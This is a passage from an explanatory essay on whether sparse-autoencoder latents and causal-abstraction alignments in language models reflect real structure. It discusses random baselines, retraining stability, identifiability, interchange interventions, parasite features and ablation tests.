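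A large language model scored the latents by reading examples of text that activated each one, writing a short description, and then using the description to predict which marked tokens activated the latent. The scores for trained and untrained versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version scored better in the smallest.

Heap and colleagues also replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared. The scores fell almost to chance, whereas an untrained network given real text had scored well. The scores evidently depend more on the text than on the training.

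Part of the explanation is simple algebra. Suppose an activation is the sum of two features, $x = 2a + 3b$, where $a$ and $b$ are directions from a large dictionary. If a layer multiplies it by a matrix of random weights $W$, the result is

$$Wx = 2(Wa) + 3(Wb)$$

The directions have changed, but there are still two features with strengths 2 and 3. If few features were active before, few are active afterwards, and an SAE can find them. Networks also contain nonlinear steps, which don't preserve this structure exactly. But when Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks, the output still looked sparse. It looked nearly as sparse when the input was noise, so a random network may also add apparent structure. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

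In the untrained models, most latents at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The score doesn't reflect this difference because a single-token description, such as "fires on the word *nature*", is about the easiest kind to write and check.

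Several commenters made this point in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE ...*. One quoted a control that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. The SAE trained on that model found many single-token features, along with others that fired on seemingly arbitrary sets of contexts and that the researchers couldn't interpret. The researchers concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

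Random baselines don't always do well. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, and probes of Othello-GPT recovered the board state far more accurately than probes of an untrained network did. A list of moves doesn't show the board state directly, the way a sentence shows its words, so a random network has much less information about the board to pass on.

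### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network alone and randomised the SAE. An SAE's encoder decides when each latent is active, and its decoder holds the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
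- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)
- **Frozen encoder:** the pattern that triggers each latent stays random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained these on two layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens. The table gives the results for one type of SAE in layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 of its 73,728 latents active at a time. Probing measures how well the best single latent predicts a property such as the topic of a text, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in while still outputting French as the language spoken there.

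| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen baselines match trained SAEs, and that the standard metrics aren't enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

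The second conclusion is better supported than the first. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Among the frozen baselines, the frozen decoder scored best on probing and the soft-frozen decoder scored best on editing. Across all layers and models, with three training runs of each version, the trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

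The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than it sounds. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. But a direction that keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point can tilt until its cosine with any feature is about 0.6, some thirty times the typical value. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of lining up with a given feature, but it doesn't have to line up. When they allowed less tilt by raising the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and with no tilt at all it was about 0.56.

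The interpretability score is a weak test of either kind of frozen decoder, because it depends on when a latent is active, and the encoder, which was still trained, determines that. The frozen encoder is therefore the meaningful test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

In some of the matches, neither version worked. The editing score averages whether the chosen fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. In the later Gemma layer and in Llama, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen SAE for Llama explained none of the variance and its probing score was exactly at chance, yet it still scored 0.485 on editing.

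They also tested SAEs on artificial activations, each with 100 entries, generated from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were common but most were rare. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features that produced the data.

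Testing latents one at a time may be unfair, since an SAE could represent concepts with groups of them. But when Korznikov and colleagues repeated the probing test with the best five latents, the best frozen version still came within 3% to 8% of the trained one. They add that people label and edit latents one at a time, which makes little sense if only groups have meaning. They describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* gives independent reasons to blame the evaluation. It audited SAEBench, the standard test suite, and found that two of the suite's metrics should not be used at all and that the others were noisier and worse at distinguishing between SAEs than expected.

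### Training the same autoencoder twice

A random baseline can show that a pattern would have appeared anyway, but not whether a trained network supports several descriptions equally well. Retraining tests for this second problem, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes as the deeper one.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. Since the latents have no particular order, Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, using an algorithm that maximizes the pairs' overall similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

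Between SAEs trained from different seeds (random starting points), only about 30% of latents were shared for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for SAEs with 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M. Adding more seeds slowly increased the proportion of latents with a match. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no match in the other eight.

The unshared latents were harder to describe on average than the shared ones, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the closest latent in the other SAE was unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the network uses.

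The amount of overlap depends heavily on the SAE. It fell as dictionaries grew or as more latents were active at once, and it rose with longer training. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents and set the rest to zero, shared fewer latents than SAEs with the usual penalty on total strength. Earlier studies of small SAEs with that penalty had found more than 90% overlap on GPT-2. The 30% figure therefore depends on both the network and the method, and it doesn't measure the share of Llama's features that are real.

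### Unstable latents in shared subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the latents that don't reappear when an SAE is retrained. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the seventh layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a similar direction. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. These figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the dictionaries are smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

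They also compared types of SAE with roughly 60 latents active at a time:

| Type of SAE | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK (one dictionary for several levels of sparsity) | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 10% |

More training reduced the instability of TopK SAEs but didn't remove it. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents were still unstable.

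Unstable latents, the ones that differ between SAEs, matter less than stable ones. They were active less than half as often and tended to respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro". Stable latents more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles. Removing unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to compensate for their lower activity.

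The directions of the unstable latents also had structure. Together they occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and their subspace in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable latents in another. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the SAEs often find the same region of activation space but divide it up differently.

They used artificial data to show that this can happen. They placed 80 features in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and put another 20 in a single plane. SAEs trained from different starting points recovered the 80 nearly every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the points in a plane.

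In GPT-2, however, the region shared by the unstable latents effectively filled about 60% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. A subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures on average 60% of the squared length of a random direction, so some overlap between runs is certain. The better evidence is that a subspace from one run described the unstable latents of other runs about as well as it described its own. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this result supports their explanation but does not prove that the explanation accounts for every unstable latent.

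They also combined the two controls by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many latents had good automated descriptions, but few were stable. Stability therefore distinguishes trained from untrained networks better than the descriptions do. It is less clear why the latents were unstable. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and in a random network each has its own unrelated direction. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has room for only a third of them, so different runs might learn latents for different tokens. If so, a larger dictionary might be more stable even though the network had learned nothing.

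### Making the answer repeatable

Some researchers try to reduce instability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed duplicates, and used those that recurred most often to start a new SAE of the original size. After brief training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) instead require each latent's encoder and decoder directions to have an inner product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) of exactly 1, which stops the two from drifting apart. In SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, this made dictionaries from different starting points more alike throughout training.

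*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) examines when independent training runs must agree. It calls an SAE nearly identifiable if such runs, given unlimited data, always produce approximately the same dictionary and strengths, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

They prove that agreement about the dictionary is not enough. Ben's dictionary of coloured shapes gives a simple example. Suppose a picture contains a blue square and a red circle, and the network adds up the directions for everything in it. Then

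$$\text{blue square} + \text{red circle} = \text{blue circle} + \text{red square}$$

because both sides add blue, red, square and circle. Two runs could learn exactly the same nine latents and still disagree about which two are active, with no difference in accuracy or sparsity.

To exclude such cases, Nelson and colleagues require the dictionary $D$ to roughly preserve the length of any list of strengths $z$ that combines the latents active on two inputs:

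$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2$$

Here $\delta$ is a number below 1, and smaller values make the condition stricter. Subtracting one description from the other in the example gives strengths of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Their squared length is 4, but the directions cancel, so $Dz$ is zero and the condition fails. Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs with small errors must nearly agree if the condition holds and the latents occur in enough different combinations and strengths. This result, like the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues, depends on accurate reconstruction.

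They then changed the ordinary TopK SAE in three stages, first allowing negative strengths, then adding a penalty that favours the condition above, and finally giving the encoder several steps to choose the active latents. The table shows the average cosine between matched directions from two runs, and the overlap between the latents that the two runs activate for the same input.

| Version | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active latents | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active latents |
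|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 11% | 0.81 | 40% |
| With negative strengths | 0.94 | 49% | 0.87 | 63% |
| With the penalty as well | 0.93 | 49% | 0.86 | 53% |
| With the longer encoder as well | 1.00 | 100% | 0.80 | 38% |

The version that was almost perfectly repeatable on artificial data was slightly less repeatable than the ordinary SAE on Pythia, a real language model. It was also the most accurate of the four on Pythia, so Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower repeatability to the difficulty of training it. Another possible explanation is that Pythia's activations lack the structure the researchers built into the artificial data, which was a sparse sum of separate directions. If real activations contain curves, an SAE has to approximate them with straight pieces, and there may be many equally good ways to do that.

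### Two coordinate systems or two rival patterns?

Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs reveal different candidate mechanisms, the mechanisms can't both be correct. That holds if the mechanisms conflict, but a low count of shared latents doesn't show that they conflict.

Suppose activations have only four entries. One SAE learns the four axes as its directions, and another learns these:

$$\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right),\ \left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12\right),\ \left(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12\right),\ \left(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right)$$

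Every cosine between an axis and one of these directions is 0.5 or −0.5, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two SAEs have no directions in common. But they give the same information about every activation. The first describes (3, 1, 0, 0) with strengths 3, 1, 0 and 0, the second with strengths 2, 2, 1 and 1, and a fixed formula converts either list into the other. This is like Davidson's example of Fahrenheit and Celsius, and the reproducible subspaces in GPT-2 suggest that some of the differences between real SAEs are of this kind.

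The latent for Supreme Court citations, however, suggests that the two SAEs can differ without contradicting each other. If one has this latent and the other has nothing that can stand in for it, they are more like incomplete lists of the same network's features.

Dennett's rival patterns, such as the two theories of Ella's beliefs, have to make different predictions. To test whether two SAEs are rivals, a researcher can first try to compute each one's strengths from the other's on new inputs. If this works in both directions, the SAEs are two coordinate systems. If it works in only one direction, one SAE lacks information that the other has. If it fails in both, the researcher can use each SAE to predict how the network will respond to a change in its activations, and then make the change. Usually one prediction should be better. The situation would resemble Ella's only if each SAE kept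 predicting better in some cases and nothing about those cases helped to improve either account.

One description of a network can be better than another even if each converts perfectly into the other. Suppose a later neuron takes the first entry of the activation and sets it to zero if it is negative, so it treats the first axis differently from every other direction. The second SAE can also describe this, but it needs all four latents. If nothing in the later layers singles out a direction in this way, no further fact determines which coordinates are the network's own.

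### Biases that reproduce

If a trained network does clearly better than copies with random weights, the input and the method can't account for the whole result. The network may still not use the pattern, though. If it doesn't beat the copies, the pattern may still be present, since the embeddings may already contain it.

Retraining rules out a lucky starting point only if each run starts from a different one. Brzozowski and Chung report that the archetypal SAE, a type known for its stability, owed that stability to a shared initialisation rather than to its design. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same random seed. They suspect this explains why another team could match latents so well between layers.

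Training runs with different seeds still share the same data. The post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features ...* considers a model trained without Wikipedia. If someone trains an SAE on the model's activations for texts that include Wikipedia, the SAE will probably find a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, perhaps every time. The post proposes a harder test, which is to tell five real latents from five invented directions using the model's weights, without the dataset. If the model has a dedicated direction for something, its weights should act differently on that direction than on an invented one.

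The method is also the same in every run. The most stable SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison use the penalty on total strength, the one that makes an SAE switch off its dog latent whenever the dog is a labrador. Retraining would produce the same gap each time. A random network hasn't been trained to group breeds of dog together, so it probably wouldn't produce such a latent. The latent would pass both controls, even though it doesn't activate every time the network represents a dog.

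## Interventions: does the pattern do causal work?

A misleading latent, like the one for dogs, can pass both controls. An intervention is a more direct test of whether the network uses a pattern, and many researchers treat it as decisive.

Joshi and colleagues use the example of a chat model that refuses some requests to explain why predicting a behavior doesn't establish its cause. Suppose a probe can predict the refusals from one layer's activations. Something earlier in the network might affect both the activations and the refusals by separate routes, in which case changing the activations would not affect the refusals. If changing them does alter how often the model refuses, that explanation is ruled out. The result still holds only for the kinds of prompt tested, and it doesn't show that this layer is the only mechanism of refusal.

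There is also a philosophical reason to intervene. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) take the view that explaining something means finding what makes a difference to it and being able to say what would have happened otherwise. By that standard, a pattern that has no effect downstream explains none of the network's behaviour, however well it compresses the activations.

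### Swapping one variable between two runs

Psychologists have long used a task in which an animal sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but other primates have not shown that they can. If the objects are whole numbers from 1 to 9, the answer is yes for (3, 3) and (7, 7), yes for (6, 4) and (5, 2), and no for (3, 3) and (5, 2).

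An obvious algorithm has two internal variables. One records whether the first pair matches, the other whether the second pair does, and the answer is yes if the two agree. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small handmade network that solves the same task. Its first layer has four neurons, two for each pair. For a pair $x_1, x_2$ they hold $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, so both are zero if the pair matches. If $p$ and $q$ are the sizes of the differences in the two pairs, the later layers compute

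$$y = \max\big(0,\ |p-q| - 0.99\,(p+q)\big)$$

and the answer is yes if $y$ is zero.

The hypothesis is that the first two neurons carry the variable "the first pair matches". To test it, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. The researcher then runs the base again, but replaces those two neurons' values with the ones from the source.

| Run | Numbers | First-layer neurons | $y$ | Answer |
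|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3, 3, 5, 2 | 0, 0, 3, 0 | 0.03 | no |
| Source | 6, 4, 7, 7 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.02 | no |
| Base with two neurons from the source | | 2, 0, 3, 0 | 0 | yes |

The corresponding change in the algorithm combines "the first pair differs" from the source with "the second pair differs" from the base. These values match, so the algorithm predicts "yes", which is what the network outputs. Neither original run output "yes", so the swap can't simply have copied the source's answer.

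Researchers call this an interchange intervention. One success proves little, so they repeat it over many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines as the proportion of pairs for which network and algorithm agree after the swap, is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

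On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, guessing would score about 50%.

If the two agree under every corresponding intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Let $L$ be the network, $H$ the algorithm, $i$ an intervention on the network and $\omega(i)$ the matching intervention on the algorithm. If $\tau$ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, the condition is

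$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

This has the same form as Carroll and Parola's condition for emergence, with interventions in place of the passage of time.

Some networks fail this test. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two networks to judge how pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread" relate logically. A version of BERT got 88% right, and the effects of swaps inside it partly matched the step-by-step logic that had generated the dataset. The other, weaker network got 46% right and showed no such structure.

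### Learning where the variables are

The handmade network keeps each variable in its own neurons, but trained networks rarely do. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe earlier work on a network trained on the matching task. No group of neurons carried the algorithm's variables, but the variables appeared after a rotation of the activation space.

To find such a rotation, researchers use distributed alignment search. They train an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that turns an activation into a new list of the same length. They swap chosen entries of that list and use the inverse map to turn the result back into an activation:

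$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{base}})\ \text{with chosen entries from}\ \phi(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only the map $\phi$ to make the network's output agree with the algorithm. It therefore selects for the result the researcher hopes to find, and a flexible enough map might produce that result whatever the network does.

Another small circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows how. It solves the matching task, but its middle layer holds two different bits. One encodes whether the first pair matches. The other is already the final answer, computed from all four objects in one step. The last layer copies the answer and does not use the first bit.

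The alignment map can keep the first bit and replace the answer with a new bit that is 1 if the first bit and the answer agree and 0 if they don't. The new bit encodes whether the second pair matches. For instance, if the first pair matches and the answer is no, the second pair must not match. The map is reversible because comparing the first bit with the new bit recovers the answer.

Suppose only the first pair matches in the base and only the second matches in the source. The answer for both is no. After the map, the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 1). Replacing the base's first entry with the source's gives (0, 0), which the inverse map turns into the answer yes, and the last layer copies it. The algorithm also predicts yes. The output and the prediction agree for every other base and source too, so the accuracy is 100%. But the inverse map is what compares the two pairs, since nothing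 in the network after the middle layer does.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can always happen. If the alignment map may be any reversible function at each layer, every algorithm for a task matches every network under interchange interventions, given five assumptions:

- It is possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as it is for texts and digital images.
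- Two different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer.
- At each layer, for every possible answer, some activation makes the rest of the network give that answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

They argue that these are mild. For example, they prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second if the weights and activations are exact real numbers.

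The proof relies on the fact that a network leaves much of its activation space unused. Even an infinite numbered list of inputs produces only scattered points in a continuous space. The map can relabel these points so that each entry in the new list of numbers identifies the whole input by itself, because a single real number can encode an entire text in its decimals. Any entry can then stand for any variable of the algorithm.

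After a swap, one entry identifies the source and the rest identify the base. No real input produces such a mixed list, so the inverse map can send it to any activation not already taken. The two inputs determine what the algorithm would answer, and by the third assumption, some activations lead the network to that answer. The map sends the mixed list to one of those. It is in effect a giant lookup table with an entry for every combination of inputs, and the only thing it requires of the network is the ability to give each possible answer.

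When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the network gives its ordinary answer whichever map is used. The proof therefore has to assume that the network solves the task.

A proof that a map exists doesn't mean anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. They used a network with three layers of 16 neurons that got more than 99% of matching problems right. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially at the third layer, which would suggest that the separate comparisons are hard to find by that point in the network. With a nonlinear map, a reversible ten-layer network, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer. When they gave the matching network random weights, so that it couldn't do the task, the most complex map still reached over 80%.

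One algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in a single step, stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues found signs that the activations contained the information, and they attribute the low accuracy to the limited capacity of their maps.

They then tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The algorithm's one variable is whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million weights, learned the task. Yet a nonlinear map gave near-perfect accuracy on models of every size when their weights were random. It did slightly worse on the two smaller models after training, perhaps because training had confined their activations to fewer directions.

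These results on random networks go beyond the theorem, since a random network doesn't solve the task. Accuracy is probably high anyway because researchers draw the base and source inputs separately, so the two are rarely the same, and only when they are the same does the network have to be right by itself. High accuracy with a powerful map is therefore no evidence that a network implements an algorithm.

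### The rock that computes everything

Philosophers met this problem decades ago. On a simple view of computation, a physical object runs a program if its states can be paired with the program's states so that the two change in step. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this view makes computation trivial. For example, a rock warming in the sun "runs" a program that alternates between states A and B if we label the rock's condition at noon A, a minute later B, a minute after that A again, and so on. With other labels, it would run any other program of the same kind.

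The labels describe only what happened, not what the rock would have done if it had been in state B at noon. David Chalmers therefore proposed that a system implements a computation only if it divides into parts that correspond to the computation's parts and affect one another in the corresponding ways. Interchange interventions can test for this in real networks.

Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the theorem of Sutter and colleagues is an even stronger triviality argument than the one about the rock, because it satisfies the causal demands that were supposed to protect the theory from that argument. The theorem doesn't apply to a rock, because it requires a network that distinguishes all its inputs and can produce every answer, and a rock doesn't give different answers to different questions. But among networks that meet these conditions, the theorem leaves no way to distinguish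 one that follows an algorithm from one that solves the task in some other way.

In response, they are inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm under any reversible map at all, since the map gives a researcher perfect control over the network. They say the far-fetched cases lack explanatory value. This keeps the definition simple, but it makes "implements" too weak to settle whether a pattern is real. Settling that requires a smaller class of maps and a justification for choosing it.

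### Restricting the map to linear functions

Most researchers allow only rotations or other linear maps. This makes sense because a layer's components start by multiplying the activation by a matrix of weights (usually after rescaling it), so they can extract a variable in one step if it lies along a direction, but not if extracting it takes a ten-layer network.

The restriction excludes the circuit that had already computed its answer. Suppose base and source have the same answer but differ in whether the first pair matches. The algorithm predicts the swap will reverse the answer, from no to yes in some cases and from yes to no in others. But the difference between source and base is the same in both kinds of cases, so a linear map changes the activation by the same amount in the same direction and can't produce both reversals.

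In the experiments on Pythia, linear maps were nearly perfect only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's improvement at the task. Linear maps therefore seem to detect something real. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they can't make it formal. They also note that the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task.

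Networks may not encode every feature linearly, though. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in a direction and its position in the vector's order of magnitude along that direction, so no linear map can separate the two. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but a search limited to linear maps would be a poor way to find one.

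Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They then imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. The neuron's output connects to nothing, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

Suppose the neuron is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the model's direction for grammatical number is −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural. "The man next to the counter" is then (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" is (1, −0.5). A rotation can pick out the diagonal between the two axes. Swapping the woman's value along this diagonal into the man's sentence adds 1 to both entries and gives (0, 0.5). The number is now plural, so the model writes "The man next to the counter are". The rotation has combined a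 direction that only detects gender with one that only steers the output, which makes it look as though the model uses gender to choose the verb. *Parasite Features* calls such combinations parasite features.

In this simplest version, a careful test would catch the mistake, because a swap between two sentences about women leaves the verb at "is" when the false rule predicts "are". Such mistakes are harder to detect in real models. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search found parasite features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, when it used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The paper concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful.

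### Charging for the map

Another option is to allow any map but penalize it for complexity, as Millhouse does with interpretations in general. The lookup table in the proof would be penalized heavily, because it takes about as many bits to state as the answers it supplies.

Roughly, specifying one direction in a 768-dimensional space at 8 bits per entry takes 6,144 bits. Correctly predicting the outcome of a swap on a yes-or-no task saves at most one bit, so the direction must correctly predict more than about 6,000 otherwise unpredictable outcomes to save more bits than it takes to specify. A complete rotation of the space has 294,528 adjustable angles and, at the same precision, would need about 2.4 million correct predictions.

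Sutter and colleagues say that there is no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, and that the same debate about probes never reached a conclusion. Measuring both in bits does give us a way to trade one against the other, but the size of a map depends on the code used to describe it, so it is unclear what to count.

A false account can also be simple. The map that wrongly showed two comparisons in a circuit with only one is itself just a single comparison of two bits. If an algorithm is short, a map can contain all of it and still be simple.

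A random network is a fairer baseline, because any success there must come from the map. In the largest Pythia model, the eight-layer map succeeded at every stage of training, but maps of one or two layers succeeded only later. So training made the algorithm easier to find in the network. How much easier it became is a fact about the network, even if people disagree about how to measure it.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids the issue by fixing the map in advance instead of training it. It keeps some of the network's activations, replaces the mechanisms behind the rest with simpler ones, and tests the smaller network with swaps on the activations it kept. Because the map is fixed, the method can't look for variables in any other set of coordinates.

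### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

The lookup table also gives no output for inputs that nobody has entered in it. Sutter and colleagues tested their trained maps on new sentences, and the maps were usually accurate. But accuracy on the Juana-and-Kristi task was low when the test sentences used names absent from training. The map had apparently learned about particular names, while the algorithm is supposed to work for any name.

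This is Ladyman and Ross's demand for projectible patterns, applied to interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard put it at the centre of their account. A child who has learned to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by the general algorithm, and who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, should be able to compare pairs of arrows too. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would correctly perform unfamiliar variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

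This restriction depends less on a researcher's taste than the others do, because the network's behavior determines whether the map still works. But someone has to choose the new inputs. The handmade network above passes every possible swap with numbers from 1 to 9. Given 1, 501, 3, 4, however, it answers no even though both pairs differ, because the difference of 500 outweighs the difference of 1. Whether it runs the matching algorithm therefore depends on the range of inputs it needs to handle, and the question has a definite answer once that range is fixed.

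Generalisation doesn't rule out every spurious pattern either. The map for the circuit with the ready-made answer works on all inputs, and a parasite feature could too. Deleting the bit that the circuit ignores, or the neuron connected to nothing, exposes both more directly, because the output stays the same.

### Switching latents off and on

Deleting a feature is called ablation. With a sparse autoencoder, a researcher encodes an activation, sets one latent to zero, rebuilds the activation and runs the rest of the network on it. Steering instead turns on a latent that would have been off.

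Ablation and steering can both mislead. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chat model's assistant persona, avoids ablation because it often makes a latent look less important than it is. Other latents may carry some of the same information, and the model may recover the missing information from another token. Steering can overstate a direction's importance because it can push the network into states that no ordinary text produces. A strong effect therefore shows that the direction can control the output, but not that the network normally uses it.

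Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, applied both tests to latents that had already passed a geometric test. Bal used a tiny artificial network that had to store 32 known features in 8 dimensions. Each feature was absent 95% of the time. The features varied in importance, and the network dropped the 10 least important and stored the other 22 in superposition. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and, for each stored feature, found the latent whose direction was closest. Bal counted the feature as recovered if the absolute cosine between the two directions was at least 0.90.

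One SAE allowed 4 active latents at a time and recovered all 22 features. Bal deliberately degraded another by allowing 13. In the degraded SAE, ablating the latent closest to the feature had no effect for 17 of the 22 features (77%, the study's headline figure), because that latent never fired in 500 trials with the feature present.

The figure, 17 out of 22, is a share of all the stored features, each paired with its closest latent, however poor the match. Bal's abstract instead presents it as the share of features that passed the 0.90 threshold and then failed the causal test. Degraded SAEs recovered only about 11% of the features on average, or two or three out of 22, and Bal names only one of the 17 that passed the threshold, with a cosine of 0.92. In the good SAE, where all 22 features passed, 2 of the matching latents (9%) never fired.

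Bal later retrained both SAEs with a stricter procedure for making results repeatable. This time the degraded SAE recovered 18 features, and 3 of their latents never fired. In the good SAE, 2 out of 22 again never fired. The degraded SAE's change from two or three recovered features to 18 suggests that its exact figures mean little.

The five failures in the second round have a common cause. The network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions along one line, like the two features that share a single number as $f_1 - f_2$. The SAE learned one latent for the line, and because latents can't be negative, it fired for only one feature of the pair. But the geometric test ignored the sign of the cosine, so the latent counted as recovering both. In one case the cosine was $-0.9997$. A test that kept the sign would have rejected all five matches.

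These latents could still be used for steering. When Bal forced one of them to a negative value, which the SAE never does, the second feature of the pair rose sharply and the others barely moved. So the direction had a precise causal effect on a feature that the latent could never detect, which makes it useful for controlling the feature but not for warning that the feature has appeared.

Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts ranging from beekeeping to law. Nobody knows the true directions in this model, so Bal estimated each one from eight sentences about the concept and eight about other things, and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and for one of them the latent never fired. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, and Bal could not tell whether the SAE, the estimated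 directions, or neither was at fault.

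## How researchers interpret the evidence: realist, pragmatic and intermediate views

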